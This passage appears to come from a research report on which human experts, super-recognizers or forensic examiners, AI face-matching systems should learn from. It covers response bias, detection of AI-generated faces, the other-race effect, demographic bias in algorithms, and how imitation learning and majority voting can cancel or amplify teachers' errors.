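The two studies found different patterns in super-recognizers' confident errors. In Towler and colleagues' study, most were false matches. Hahn and colleagues found that super-recognizers were more cautious on different-person pairs, and that their confident errors were more common on same-person pairs, where an error is a miss. The studies used different photographs and selected super-recognizers differently. They had only seven and eight different-person pairs, respectively, so one or two pairs of very close lookalikes could explain the conflict. The evidence that super-recognizers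 prefer extreme ratings is therefore stronger than the evidence that they lean towards answering "same person".

Hahn and colleagues also measured agreement within each group using weighted kappa, which counts close ratings as partial agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa near 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa averaged 0.48 between two examiners and 0.26 between two super-recognizers, a significant difference. A developer would therefore need ratings from more super-recognizers than examiners to get an equally stable average for each pair of faces. Hahn and colleagues note that the scale was modeled on forensic casework, and that super-recognizers might agree more on a scale designed for them.

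Super-recognizers have some insight into their own ability. In both groups, people who were more confident overall tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.54 for super-recognizers and 0.29 for examiners. If you picked two super-recognizers at random, the more confident one would be the more accurate one about 77 percent of the time, compared with about 64 percent for two examiners. But these correlations only help identify who is likely to be good at the task. A court that hears one opinion about one pair of photographs needs to know whether the same person becomes less confident when wrong, and examiners did better on this measure in the proficiency test.

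### What each error costs

An invented example shows why the kind of error can matter more than the number of errors. Clara and David each compare 1,000 pairs of photographs, and half the pairs show two different people. Clara makes 25 false matches and 65 misses, and David makes 60 false matches and 30 misses, so both make 90 errors. The last three columns give each person's weighted error total when the two kinds of error count equally, when a false match counts ten times as much as a miss, and when a miss counts ten times as much as a false match.

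| Judge | False matches | Misses | Equal costs | False match costs 10 | Miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 25 | 65 | 90 | 315 | 675 |
| David | 60 | 30 | 90 | 630 | 360 |

Clara would be the better model for a machine that gives evidence in court, and David for one that searches crowds for a missing child. In that search, a false match may take only a few minutes to check, while a miss could be a disaster.

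Which person is the better model also depends on how common each type of pair is. Suppose 10,000 travelers pass through a passport desk and 100 of them are impostors. A false match admits an impostor, and a miss stops an honest traveler. At the same error rates as before, Clara would admit 5 impostors and stop 1,287 honest travelers, while David would admit 12 and stop 594. If admitting an impostor is ten times as bad as stopping an honest traveler, Clara's errors are as bad as stopping 1,337 honest travelers, and David's are as bad as stopping 714. David is the better model as long as admitting an impostor is less than 99 times as bad as stopping an honest traveler.

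Towler and colleagues make similar recommendations for people. They would give super-recognizers jobs such as border control, surveillance and searching crowds, where missing someone is the main danger and further checks can catch a false match. They would leave court evidence and asylum decisions to examiners. The advice about courts is better supported, because both studies found that super-recognizers prefer extreme ratings. The advice to use super-recognizers to avoid misses relies on their tendency to answer "same person", which Hahn and colleagues did not find.

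A developer may not need to copy the right response bias in the first place. Psychologists measure how well a judge separates the two kinds of pair, apart from any bias, with a quantity called sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H and F are the same shares as in the formula for the criterion. Clara's sensitivity is 2.77 and David's is 2.73, so they are almost equally good at telling matches from non-matches and differ mainly in how readily they declare a match. If a machine learned to give graded ratings like David's, its operator could raise the threshold for a match and get close to Clara's mix of errors.

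Overconfidence is harder to correct. If a judge gives the top rating both to genuine matches and to some pairs of strangers, no threshold can reject those strangers without also rejecting the genuine matches. Examiners' mistakes tend to fall near the middle of the scale, so an operator can send cases with middle ratings for another check. This is a reason to prefer examiners' ratings even for a task where their response bias would be wrong.

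### AI-generated faces

Super-recognizers have a much smaller advantage at telling photographs of real people from AI-generated faces. *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by James Dunn and colleagues, *Too good to be true*, in which 36 super-recognizers and 89 controls judged 200 faces, half of them AI-generated. The controls were motivated and had above-average face recognition. Super-recognizers were right 57.3 percent of the time and controls 50.7 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

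Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, cite an earlier version of that study and put the difference at 0.55 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen super-recognizer would beat a randomly chosen control about 65 percent of the time. The equivalent figure for super-recognizers against students in the passport eye-movement study is about 90 percent. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the drop, because the controls in the newer study were better than average at recognizing faces. According to *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), an article from UNSW, the researchers' own university, the groups overlapped a great deal and some controls outperformed super-recognizers.

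The super-recognizers were more likely to classify very average faces as artificial, which is a useful cue because generated faces tend to be unusually average, with few of the quirks of real ones. Controls relied more on age and often assumed that older-looking faces were real. Super-recognizers were also more likely to be right when they felt confident, but controls were not.

Dunn and colleagues then combined the answers of several participants. According to Dolan, pooling eight super-recognizers improved accuracy significantly, while pooling eight controls did not help. This could be because pooling cancels random mistakes but helps little when each person is barely better than chance, as the controls were. If eight people are each right 57.3 percent of the time and make independent errors, a majority vote (with a coin toss to settle ties) is right about 66 percent of the time. If each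 is right 50.7 percent of the time, the vote is right only about 51.5 percent of the time. Gray and colleagues note that another study did find a benefit from pooling, so the result for lay people may depend on the images.

Gray and colleagues tested 283 super-recognizers and 381 controls on fakes from a newer generator, StyleGAN3. In the first experiment, participants saw one face at a time and decided whether it was real. Without training, super-recognizers spotted 41 percent of the fakes, and two groups of controls spotted 30 and 31 percent. All groups tended to answer "real", which partly explains the low figures. Super-recognizers' sensitivity, a measure that corrects for this tendency, was 0.02, no better than guessing. The controls' was about −0.5, meaning they were more likely to answer "fake" for a real face than for a fake one.

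Other participants got about five minutes of training first. They saw six generated faces with visible faults, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and then judged practice faces with feedback. Trained super-recognizers spotted 64 percent of the fakes, and trained controls spotted 51 percent. Sensitivity rose to 0.74 for super-recognizers but only to about zero for controls. The trained controls therefore did about as well as super-recognizers without training.

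In a second experiment, participants saw a real face and a generated one side by side and had to pick the fake, so a bias towards answering "real" could not affect the score. Untrained super-recognizers were right 54 percent of the time and untrained controls 42 percent, which was again worse than chance. Trained super-recognizers scored 64 percent and trained controls 48 percent. If eight untrained controls made independent errors and took a vote, their accuracy would fall from 42 percent to about 33 percent, because voting amplifies a shared tendency to choose wrongly. A machine trained on the majority opinion of lay people would learn this tendency too.

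Training helped both groups by a similar amount. Gray and colleagues infer that super-recognizers' natural advantage does not come from spotting visible faults, because if it did, learning about those faults would have helped them less. This is reasonable, but the trained and untrained participants were different people, and the study might have missed a modest difference in how much each group gained. In the first experiment, the researchers also excluded 27 of 90 untrained super-recognizers for failing attention checks, a higher proportion than in the control groups.

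Neither experiment included forensic examiners, so it is unclear whether careful comparison of features would help. It might not, because examiners normally compare two photographs, and a generated face has no original to compare it with.

The results may not apply to newer generators either. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* used faces from a diffusion model, a different kind of image generator, and found that people judged real faces to be real more often than generated ones. People also rated the generated faces as more distinctive. A machine that learned from super-recognizers to treat very average faces as likely fakes might therefore do badly on these images, even if it copied the super-recognizers perfectly.

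## The other-race effect weighed against the accuracy of experts

Researchers have measured the accuracy of experts mostly on white faces. In the test that Phillips and colleagues gave to examiners, super-recognizers and students, 18 of the 20 pairs showed white people and two showed East Asian people, as Jeckeln, Marquis and colleagues (2023) note in *Human-Machine Comparison for Cross-Race Face Verification*. But people are usually less accurate with faces from racial groups other than their own, which psychologists call the other-race effect. White super-recognizers still judge such faces better than other white people do, but they lose much of their lead over people who grew up among those faces. In a 2024 test, forensic examiners lost their lead over untrained people altogether. The best people for an AI to imitate on faces from one population may therefore be only average on faces from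 another.

### How large the effect is

Most measurements of the other-race effect come from memory tests. In the Cambridge Face Memory Test, people learn six faces and then pick them out of groups of three. The test has versions with white faces and with Chinese faces. *Do Individual Differences in Face Recognition Ability Moderate the Other Ethnicity Effect?* (Childs, Jones and colleagues, 2021) lists earlier studies that compared scores on two versions, where the advantage for own-race faces ranged from 0.5 to 1.24 standard deviations.

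The effect also appears in face matching, which requires no memory. *Super-Recognisers show an advantage for other race face identification* (Robertson, Black and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment that imitated passport control. Mexican American participants misjudged 20 percent of pairs of Mexican American faces and 30 percent of pairs of African American faces.

A result from one group of viewers is ambiguous, though, because one set of photographs may be harder. Wang, Laming and Andrews (2022), in *Covariation in the recognition of own-race and other-race faces*, dealt with this by testing 70 white and 70 Asian students at the University of York on the same pairs. The Asian students had grown up in East Asia and had spent an average of 13 months in Britain. Everyone judged 90 pairs of Asian men, 90 of white men and 90 of Black men. The table gives the share of correct answers for the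 Asian and white faces, averaged over same-person and different-person pairs.

| Viewers | Asian faces | White faces |
|---|---|---|
| Asian students | 71.5% | 72% |
| White students | 60.5% | 76.5% |

If Wang and colleagues had tested only the Asian students, they would have missed the other-race effect because the Asian pairs were harder. Comparing the two groups on the same faces solves this problem. The Asian students were 11 points better than the white students on Asian faces, and the white students were 4.5 points better on white faces. Averaging these differences gives an estimated effect of about 8 points that does not depend on which set was harder. For this reason, Cavazos, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms*, define the effect as an interaction between the race of the viewer and the race of the face.

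The effect may not be equally strong in every group. According to the review *The impact of minority status on the cross race effect*, a 2001 meta-analysis found it significantly stronger in white than in Black participants.

### Experience and group bias

The most common explanation for the other-race effect is experience. Cavazos and colleagues describe how people learn to use the features that best separate the faces they see every day. These features work less well on faces that differ from one another in other ways. Studies of people who grew up among another group support this. In one study that Childs and colleagues list, adopted Asian children in Belgium recognized Asian and white faces about equally well. In another, East Asians born and raised around Toronto recognized white faces about as well as East Asian ones.

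Questionnaires about contact with other groups give much weaker support to the idea that experience accounts for the other-race effect. Self-reported contact explained under 3 percent of the variation in the effect in the 2001 meta-analysis, and Childs and colleagues found no influence of contact in their sample, where almost everyone reported very little of it. Perhaps a count of adult friends is a poor measure of how many faces somebody learned to tell apart as a child.

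The rival explanation is group bias, in which people classify an other-race face as an outsider's and then make less effort to identify it. Some experiments have produced a similar drop in accuracy by dividing people into groups unrelated to race.

Wang and colleagues tested the group-bias account. They found that people's skill with own-race faces correlated with their skill with other-race faces, at between 0.42 and 0.62. If people process outsiders' faces differently, one skill should be a poor guide to the other. The Asian students spent less time on Asian faces than on white ones, and the white students spent about the same time on both, whereas people should spend longer on faces from their own group if they care more about them. The pairs that were difficult for one group also tended to be difficult for the other.

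Wang and colleagues make a good case that people use much the same process for all faces, but a weaker case against group bias. If bias took ten points off everybody's score for other-race faces, the students would still rank in the same order and the correlation would not change. Time is also a rough measure of effort. And bias and lack of experience can work together, as Wang and colleagues accept, because people who avoid another group will get less experience with its faces.

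Imitating a group also depends on which pairs it gets wrong. White and Asian students agreed closely about which pairs of white faces were difficult (correlations of 0.84 for same-person pairs and 0.74 for different-person pairs), but less closely about Asian faces (0.52 and 0.38). On Asian faces, the white students made more mistakes than the Asian students, and partly on different pairs. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since the white students were often close to guessing.

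The students also sorted 20 photographs of two men into piles, one for each person they thought they saw. The correct number was two, but white students made an average of 5.8 piles with white faces and 7.5 with Asian faces. They were more likely to split one Asian man into several people, even though people often say that members of another group all look alike to them. They also mixed up the two men more often when the faces were Asian, so a machine that learned from these students could pick up both extra misses and extra false matches.

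What a developer should do about the other-race effect depends on its cause. If white raters did badly on Asian faces because they weren't trying, a developer could pay them more or ask them to concentrate. If they lack experience, the developer needs other raters. Most of the evidence suggests the cause is lack of experience.

### Whether super-recognizers escape it

*The Limits of Super Recognition* (Bate, Bennetts and colleagues, 2019) compared eight white super-recognizers, all British police officers, with 35 white and 28 Asian lay people. On the memory test with Chinese faces, three super-recognizers did significantly better than the white lay people, and the other five scored at least 1.5 standard deviations above the white average. None did significantly better than the Asian lay people. In matching pairs of Asian faces, five beat the white lay people, but none beat the Asian lay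 people.

Between the white and Asian matching tests, the super-recognizers' scores fell by 0.79 standard deviations, about as much as the white lay people's, which fell by 0.75. Bate and colleagues conclude that the police gain nothing by using a white super-recognizer on Asian faces if an ordinary Asian person is available.

This conclusion goes further than the results. The study compared each super-recognizer separately with the Asian lay people, so a person had to score about two standard deviations above the Asian average to count as better. Bate and colleagues estimate that the tests had just over an even chance of detecting a difference that large. Yet all eight super-recognizers scored above the Asian average on the memory test, by between 0.3 and 1.2 standard deviations. If they were no better than the Asian lay people, this would be about as likely as eight heads in a row. The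 results suggest that white super-recognizers have a small advantage over ordinary Asian viewers on Asian faces, compared with a lead of two to three standard deviations over white lay people on white faces. The advantage might be even smaller against people who had always lived in Asia, since most of the Asian participants were living in Britain.

Robertson and colleagues tested a larger group of 35 white super-recognizers and 360 white controls on pairs of white faces and pairs of Egyptian faces. Super-recognizers were right on 97 percent of the white pairs and 94 percent of the Egyptian pairs, while controls were right on 91 and 86 percent. The super-recognizers were more accurate than the controls on both sets, but they also did worse on the Egyptian faces. Their drop of 3 points was not significantly smaller than the controls' drop of 5.

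There was no Egyptian control group, so part of both drops may have occurred because the Egyptian pairs were harder. Robertson and colleagues give a rough way to check. In an earlier experiment, white students scored 81 percent on the white pairs and 74 percent on the Egyptian ones. Egyptian viewers in a different study had taken a longer test that included three quarters of these Egyptian pairs, and scored 78 percent on those pairs. On these figures, a little over half of the students' 7-point drop would be due to an other-race effect and the rest to difficulty.

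In the same figures, the super-recognizers' 94 percent is well above the Egyptian viewers' 78 percent. Robertson and colleagues nevertheless expect an Egyptian viewer to outperform a white super-recognizer, because they read the study by Bate and colleagues as showing that native viewers did better than super-recognizers. That study showed only that no super-recognizer did significantly better than the native viewers. A comparison across separate studies can't establish which group is more accurate, especially when the volunteers came from a database of people interested in face recognition and even the controls scored unusually well. But it doesn't support the idea that outside experts are worse than ordinary native viewers.

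Studies of small groups of super-recognizers don't settle whether the other-race effect shrinks as ability rises. Childs and colleagues studied the whole range of ability in 400 white and 424 Asian students from seven countries. Each student took three versions of the memory test. One version measured general ability, and the difference between scores on the other two measured the other-race effect. People chosen for an extreme score on one test tend to score closer to average on the next, which can look like a change in the effect. Using a separate test for ability avoids this problem.

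On tests scored out of 72, white students scored about 4 points lower on Asian faces than on white faces, and Asian students scored about 6 points lower on white faces than on Asian faces. Neither gap changed noticeably with ability. For white students, the estimated change was 0.16 points per standard deviation of ability (95 percent confidence interval −0.63 to 0.94). A white student two standard deviations above average would therefore probably still have a gap, somewhere between about 2 and 5 points. The study tested memory for faces, not face matching, and few of the students can have been super-recognizers.

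The three studies agree that greater ability raises accuracy on all faces but leaves most of the other-race effect in place. Bate and colleagues sound more pessimistic than Robertson and colleagues mainly because they compared white super-recognizers with people from the same group as the faces, while Robertson and colleagues compared them with other white people. A developer who can recruit only white raters should choose super-recognizers, even for Asian or Egyptian faces, but one who can also recruit Asian or Egyptian raters has less reason to.

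Developers should also test raters on the population that the machine will judge. When Bate and colleagues averaged each super-recognizer's scores for matching Asian, Arab and Black faces, four of the eight scored at least 1.96 standard deviations above the mean for white lay people. Two of those four had not stood out at matching white faces, so a test with white faces would have been a poor way to find them.

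### Whether examiners escape it

*Perceptual Expertise of Forensic Examiners and Reviewers* (Yates, Cavazos, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2024) reports a laboratory test in which examiners were more accurate than untrained people on faces of their own race, but only about as accurate on faces of a different race. Examiners compare faces feature by feature and rely less on a quick impression, which might be expected to help them with other-race faces too.

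The examiners did not have the time and tools they use in casework, as Yates, Cavazos and colleagues (2023) explained in *Who Is That?*, an earlier version of the paper. This is a serious limitation, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since the examiners kept their lead on own-race faces under the same conditions. They may have learned which features are useful mainly from the faces they see at work, and those features may be less useful for other faces. If so, their training would increase the other-race effect, because it would improve their accuracy on only one group's faces.

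Nobody seems to have published a cross-race test of examiners in 2025 or 2026, so we don't know whether they would regain their lead if they had weeks to work and their usual software. Until somebody runs that test, a developer has better evidence for imitating super-recognizers than examiners on faces from an unfamiliar population. The examiners' caution would still be valuable, but nobody has shown that they stay as cautious with faces of another race.

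### The same gap and a higher ratio

An expert can be more accurate than a lay person for everyone and also more unequal, as an invented example shows. The lay person judges 80 percent of own-race pairs and 70 percent of other-race pairs correctly, while the expert judges 95 and 85 percent correctly. Each judges 1,000 pairs of each kind.

| Judge | Own-race errors | Other-race errors | Difference | Ratio |
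|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay person | 200 | 300 | 100 | 1.5 |
| Expert | 50 | 150 | 100 | 3 |

The expert makes half as many errors as the lay person on other-race faces, but both have an error rate 10 percentage points higher on other-race faces than on own-race faces. The expert is therefore three times as likely to be wrong about an other-race face as about an own-race face, compared with one and a half times for the lay person.

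Real results follow the same pattern. In Robertson and colleagues' study, the controls' error rate rose from 9 percent on white faces to 14 percent on Egyptian faces, a ratio of about 1.6. The super-recognizers' rate rose from 3 to 6 percent, a ratio of 2. The model that Childs and colleagues fitted to white students' scores predicts that a student of average ability will make 18.4 errors on white faces and 22.3 on Asian faces. For a student two standard deviations above average, it predicts 8.3 and 12.0. The ratio rises from about 1.2 to 1.4, while the gap stays close to 4 errors.

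The expert is the better choice both for minimizing the number of people who suffer an error and for protecting the group that fares worst. The gap gives no reason to prefer either. Only the ratio favors the lay person, and it is a strange goal by itself, because a developer could improve it without helping anyone, by making the machine worse on own-race faces. A machine that was wrong about 30 percent of own-race faces and 30 percent of other-race faces would have a perfect ratio of 1.

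The ratio still matters in some cases, such as when errors lead to searches or arrests. Other-race faces account for 60 percent of the lay person's errors and 75 percent of the expert's, and people from the affected group will notice that most of the burden falls on them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition to look for shoplifters. Regulators banned the company from using it in stores for five years, partly because the rate of false alarms was higher in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities.

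The benefit of fewer errors also depends on how often people use the machine. Matching the expert halves the errors per comparison, but if the police trusted the better machine enough to make more than twice as many comparisons, the total number of other-race errors would rise.

Even the finding of an equal gap depends on the scale. If we count correct answers instead of errors, the ratio of own-race to other-race scores is slightly lower for the expert (1.12) than for the lay person (1.14). On the sensitivity scale (d′), assuming no response bias, the lay person's score drops by 0.63 from own-race to other-race faces and the expert's by 1.22. A fall from 95 to 85 percent takes a larger loss of ability than a fall from 80 to 70, so an equal gap in percentage points does not prove that experts and lay people lose the same amount of ability. Sanon (2026) reports in *Certifying fairness in face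 recognition* that the company Fime and academic partners reached a similar conclusion about machines, that no single measure of fairness is reliable.

For most uses, the number of errors in the worst-off group seems the best measure to start with. It directly counts the people harmed, and a developer can't improve it by treating another group worse. By this measure, the expert in the example is the better model if the only alternative is a lay person of the same race.

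The choice changes when lay people from the other group are available. Suppose the expert and the first lay person are white, the other-race faces are Chinese, and a Chinese lay person is right about 80 percent of the time on Chinese faces. The white expert's lead over the Chinese lay person is only 5 points, compared with 15 over the white lay person. If three Chinese lay people voted and their errors were independent, they would be right about 90 percent of the time and would beat the expert. The actual gain would be smaller because people tend to find the same pairs difficult. Adding more white experts would help even less with the other-race effect, since averaging does not remove a bias they all share.

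Ordinary people from the relevant population can therefore be about as useful to learn from as an outside expert, and they are much easier to find. They have learned which differences between those faces are informative, and some of the expert's errors come from never having learned this. The best model would be an expert from the same population as the faces, and Bate and colleagues recommend that the police look for super-recognizers in a variety of ethnic groups. (A model that predicts how people will see a resemblance might include own-group bias on purpose, but a machine that decides identity has no use for it.)

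### How machines acquire the effect without imitating anyone

A developer cannot avoid the other-race effect just by training on identity labels. The clearest early evidence came from simple neural networks in the 1990s. Researchers trained one mostly on white faces and another mostly on Asian faces, and each was better at identifying the faces it had seen more often. According to Cavazos and colleagues, later studies found this bias only in networks that learned their features from the training faces, not in those whose features were fixed in advance. The networks had no human opinions to copy, so the training faces were enough to produce the bias.

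Commercial software showed a similar pattern in a 2006 evaluation. Researchers combined eight algorithms from France, Germany and the United States into one system and five from China, Japan and South Korea into another. The Western system was more accurate on white faces and the East Asian system on East Asian faces. People who judged some of the same images also did slightly better on faces of their own race, but their accuracy varied much less across races than the systems' did. The researchers could not inspect the algorithms, so different training data is a likely but unproven explanation.

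Training data does not fully explain the bias in face recognition algorithms. In a 2012 study that Cavazos and colleagues describe, training on equal numbers of faces from each group reduced the bias but did not remove it. The direction of the bias also varies between algorithms. In one comparison of four algorithms, the two newer ones did better on African American faces and the two older ones did better on white faces. The human other-race effect is more predictable, because one can usually guess from where a person grew up which faces they will find hard.

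An algorithm can also look fair on one measure and not on another. Cavazos and colleagues tested four algorithms on white and East Asian faces, and all four needed a higher threshold for East Asian faces to produce the same rate of false matches. An operator who sets one threshold for everybody will therefore get more false matches among East Asian people. AUC can miss this because it averages over all thresholds, while operators often choose a strict one that allows only one false match in 1,000 or 10,000 comparisons. The bias was also larger on difficult pairs, so tests with easy photographs will underestimate it.

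### A test balanced for difficulty

Jeckeln and colleagues compared people with newer networks. They used an open-source version of ArcFace to search a large collection for pairs of Black faces and pairs of white faces that were difficult for it, which left 83 pairs. They then tested 37 people on these and kept the 20 pairs that people found hardest, ten of each race. They gave the resulting test to 54 Black and 51 white participants.

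The researchers had chosen pairs that ArcFace got wrong, so it scored far below guessing, with 0.12 on white faces and 0.20 on Black faces. Inception-ResNet, another open-source network, scored 1.00 on white faces but only 0.72 on Black faces. Two commercial systems, from Idemia and Rank One Computing, made no errors. People did much worse, with median AUCs between 0.60 and 0.67.

The AUC for each race compared each of only five same-person pairs with each of five different-person pairs, making 25 comparisons. Inception-ResNet got 18 of the 25 right on Black faces. One badly scored pair can make five comparisons wrong, so the size of the system's bias is very uncertain. The perfect scores are also weak evidence, because twenty pairs of clear frontal photographs cannot show whether a system makes one false match in 1,000 for white people and three for Black people. Jeckeln and colleagues say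 their results do not show that the best systems are racially fair.

People showed no other-race effect on the test, but this was to be expected, because the researchers had chosen the 20 pairs so that Black and white participants would do about equally well on both kinds of face. The balancing is useful for testing machines, because if a machine does worse on faces of one race, the reason is unlikely to be that those pairs were harder for people. To measure the effect in people, researchers would need to choose pairs without looking at how each group performed on them.

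### Recent systems

The largest evaluations come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its 2019 study tested 189 algorithms on more than 18 million images of 8.5 million people and reported that most algorithms were more accurate for some demographic groups than for others. In some experiments, these differences were orders of magnitude larger for the most biased algorithm than for the least biased. NIST has since published a table, *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025, that summarizes how both kinds of error vary with age, sex and race for each algorithm. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the latest results still show such differences, although the most accurate algorithms have changed.

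*Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (November 2026) gives an idea of how large demographic differences in error rates can be in police work. The study used 4,991 synthetic people and checked the results against real faces. On video, with a threshold that allowed one false match in 1,000 comparisons overall, one system's false match rate for Indonesian and Afro-Caribbean faces was 2 to 2.5 times the average. An Indonesian or Afro-Caribbean person would therefore be falsely matched about once in every 400 to 500 comparisons with a stranger from the test.

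In the same study, researchers converted the system's scores into likelihood ratios, which measure how many times more probable a score is if two images show the same person than if they show different people. When they used one formula for every group, the ratios for security camera stills were too high for Afro-Caribbean faces and too low for European faces. The most overstated and most understated groups differed by a factor of about seven. A court that relied on the single formula would give too much weight to a match between two Afro-Caribbean faces, even if the system had learned only from correct identity labels.

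## What a machine inherits from the people it imitates

A machine that imitates many people can become more accurate than any of them, because mistakes that differ from person to person cancel out. But it keeps the mistakes that most of them share, and may make those even more often than they do. For example, people tend to be worse at recognizing faces of other races, and combining their judgments can make this other-race effect worse if they all find the same faces misleading.

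### From people's answers to a machine's answers

In imitation learning, a developer collects examples of what people did and trains a model to predict them. For face matching, each example would be a pair of photographs with one person's answer. The model gives every possible answer a probability, and training raises the probability of the answer the person actually gave. Suppose 70 of 100 teachers call a pair "same person" and 30 call it "different people". The model makes the smallest prediction error if it gives "same person" a probability of 70 percent, whichever answer is correct. With enough data, it therefore learns the mix of its teachers' answers, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, write as an average:

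f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

Here x is the pair of photographs, y is an answer, k is the number of teachers, and fᵢ(y|x) is the chance that teacher i gives answer y for pair x.

The developer then has to choose how the model turns this mix into a single answer. If the model samples from the mix, it answers "same person" 70 percent of the time, much like a teacher picked at random. If it always gives the most common answer, that amounts to a majority vote of the teachers. A setting called temperature allows for options between these two. It usually works by raising each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the split stays at 70 to 30. At 0.5 it becomes 84 to 16, and close to zero the model almost always answers "same person".

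### Scattered and shared errors

Suppose five judges each get 70 percent of pairs right and make their errors independently. All five are right on 16.8 percent of pairs, exactly four on 36.0 percent, and exactly three on 30.9 percent, so the majority is right on about 84 percent. But suppose some pairs are so misleading that each judge gets only 40 percent of them right. The majority is then right on only about 32 percent of those pairs (1.0 + 7.7 + 23.0). Adding judges strengthens both effects. With 25 judges, the majority is right on about 98 percent of the ordinary pairs and 15 percent of the misleading ones.

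The other-race effect does not usually push people's average accuracy below 50 percent. But Wang and colleagues' white students averaged about 60 percent on Asian faces, and an average like that can include many pairs that most viewers get wrong. Suppose white teachers are right 80 percent of the time on fair pairs and 40 percent of the time on misleading pairs, and that a tenth of the pairs of white faces and half of the pairs of Asian faces are misleading.

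| Who decides | White faces | Asian faces | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One teacher | 76% | 60% | 16 points |
| Majority of 5 | 88% | 63% | 25 points |
| Majority of 25 | 92% | 58% | 34 points |
| Majority of a very large group | 90% | 50% | 40 points |

A very large group does worse on Asian faces than a single teacher because it gets every misleading pair wrong. The gap grows from 16 to 40 points even though no teacher has become more biased. A model trained on many such teachers would match the last row if it always gave the most common answer, and the first row if it sampled.

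These numbers are invented, and the real effect depends on how many pairs mislead most viewers. Average accuracy can't show this, so researchers would have to report how many people got each pair right. Some Asian pairs may mislead mainly white viewers, since Wang and colleagues' two groups of students agreed only moderately about which ones were difficult. Teachers from another group would help most on those pairs. If white teachers are right about a pair 40 percent of the time and Asian teachers 75 percent of the time, the most common answer becomes correct once Asian teachers give more than about 29 percent of the answers. Extra white experts would help only if they were right about that pair more than half the time.

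Teachers who agree closely can still be wrong. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement between the people who label data, warns that similar experts may agree closely and still amplify biases they share. Professional training could contribute to this. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) compared the eye movements of five radiologists on 41 chest X-rays and found correlations of 0.55 for horizontal and 0.58 for vertical position, which it attributes to routines from clinical training. If forensic examiners' relatively close agreement also comes partly from a shared routine, pooling their judgments may remove fewer errors.

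### Chess players below a rating cap

Zhang and colleagues worked out when an imitator can beat its teachers. They call it transcendence when a model's average score on a test is higher than that of its best single teacher:

R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ)

A model that samples from the learned mix of its teachers' answers provably can't beat the best teacher, because its score is the average of the teachers' scores. If three teachers are right 60, 70 and 80 percent of the time, the model is right 70 percent of the time. At a low temperature, the model favors the most common answers, so it can beat the best teacher, but only if those answers score better than that teacher does.

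Two simple cases meet this condition. One is a single teacher who knows the right answer but sometimes slips at random. The other is a group of specialists who each know one area and guess at random elsewhere, as long as the test covers at least two of their areas. Random guesses spread evenly over the possible answers, so the correct answer from the specialist who knows it makes that answer the most common. The proof doesn't cover people who share a misconception, because they don't guess at random. It also assumes that data is unlimited and that every teacher is equally likely to label any item.

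To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on records of human games from the chess website Lichess. Each network learned only from games by players below a rating cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500, with higher ratings indicating stronger players. The networks learned to predict the text of a game one character at a time, without seeing a board or being given the rules. Each then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

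At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of about 1500, well above any player they had learned from. The network with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap. Lowering the temperature raised the 1000-cap network's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play reasonable moves, with occasional blunders that differ from player to player.

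Zhang and colleagues think the third network failed because stronger players vary less in their moves. They measured this variety in common positions, and it fell as the cap rose. But a network of this size may also be unable to play much better than 1500 without seeing the board, since all three ended up near that level. Training a larger network on the same games would help distinguish these explanations. Zhang and colleagues also stress that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

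### When teachers share a misconception

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, on text that simulated teachers wrote about a fictional world. When there were 100 teachers who each knew only 20 percent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the teachers'.

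About 20 of the 100 simulated teachers gave the right name, but it was usually still the most common answer because the other 80 scattered theirs over many wrong names. In face matching, the only wrong answer to a same-person pair is "different people" (unless the judge may answer "inconclusive"), so every error adds a vote to the same wrong answer. That is why, in the arithmetic for misleading faces, a vote among judges who were right 40 percent of the time made things worse. A machine that imitates people therefore needs more accurate teachers for face matching than for questions with many possible answers.

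Abreu and colleagues accept that real non-experts often share misconceptions, which makes a majority vote unreliable. They describe another way to beat the teachers, called skill selection, in which people mostly answer the questions they know about. For two teachers, a and b, a model that learns the resulting mix can beat both only if

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

Here r is how well a teacher does on item x, g is the chance that this teacher supplied the answer, and E is the average over all test items. In words, the better teacher for an item must tend to be the one who answered it.

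For example, a white rater and a Chinese rater might each judge 80 percent of face pairs from their own group correctly, and 60 percent from the other group. The test has equal numbers of white and Chinese pairs. If both raters label everything, a model that samples from their answers is right 70 percent of the time, the same as each rater alone. If each rater instead supplies 90 percent of the answers for their own group's faces, the model is right 78 percent of the time on both kinds of face, which is more accurate than either rater even without a majority vote. A developer can arrange this by sending each rater mostly the faces they know best. Abreu and colleagues also discuss combining facts that no single teacher has all of, but this is less relevant to judging a pair of photographs.

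Another option is to give more weight to answers from people with more expertise. This requires a record of who gave each answer, and *REALM* (2026) points out that standard training on pooled labels discards that record. The paper proposes a training method that accounts for each person's expertise. As a control, it includes labels from 82 trained raters, where the method should not help because the raters are of similar quality.

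### Copying where people look

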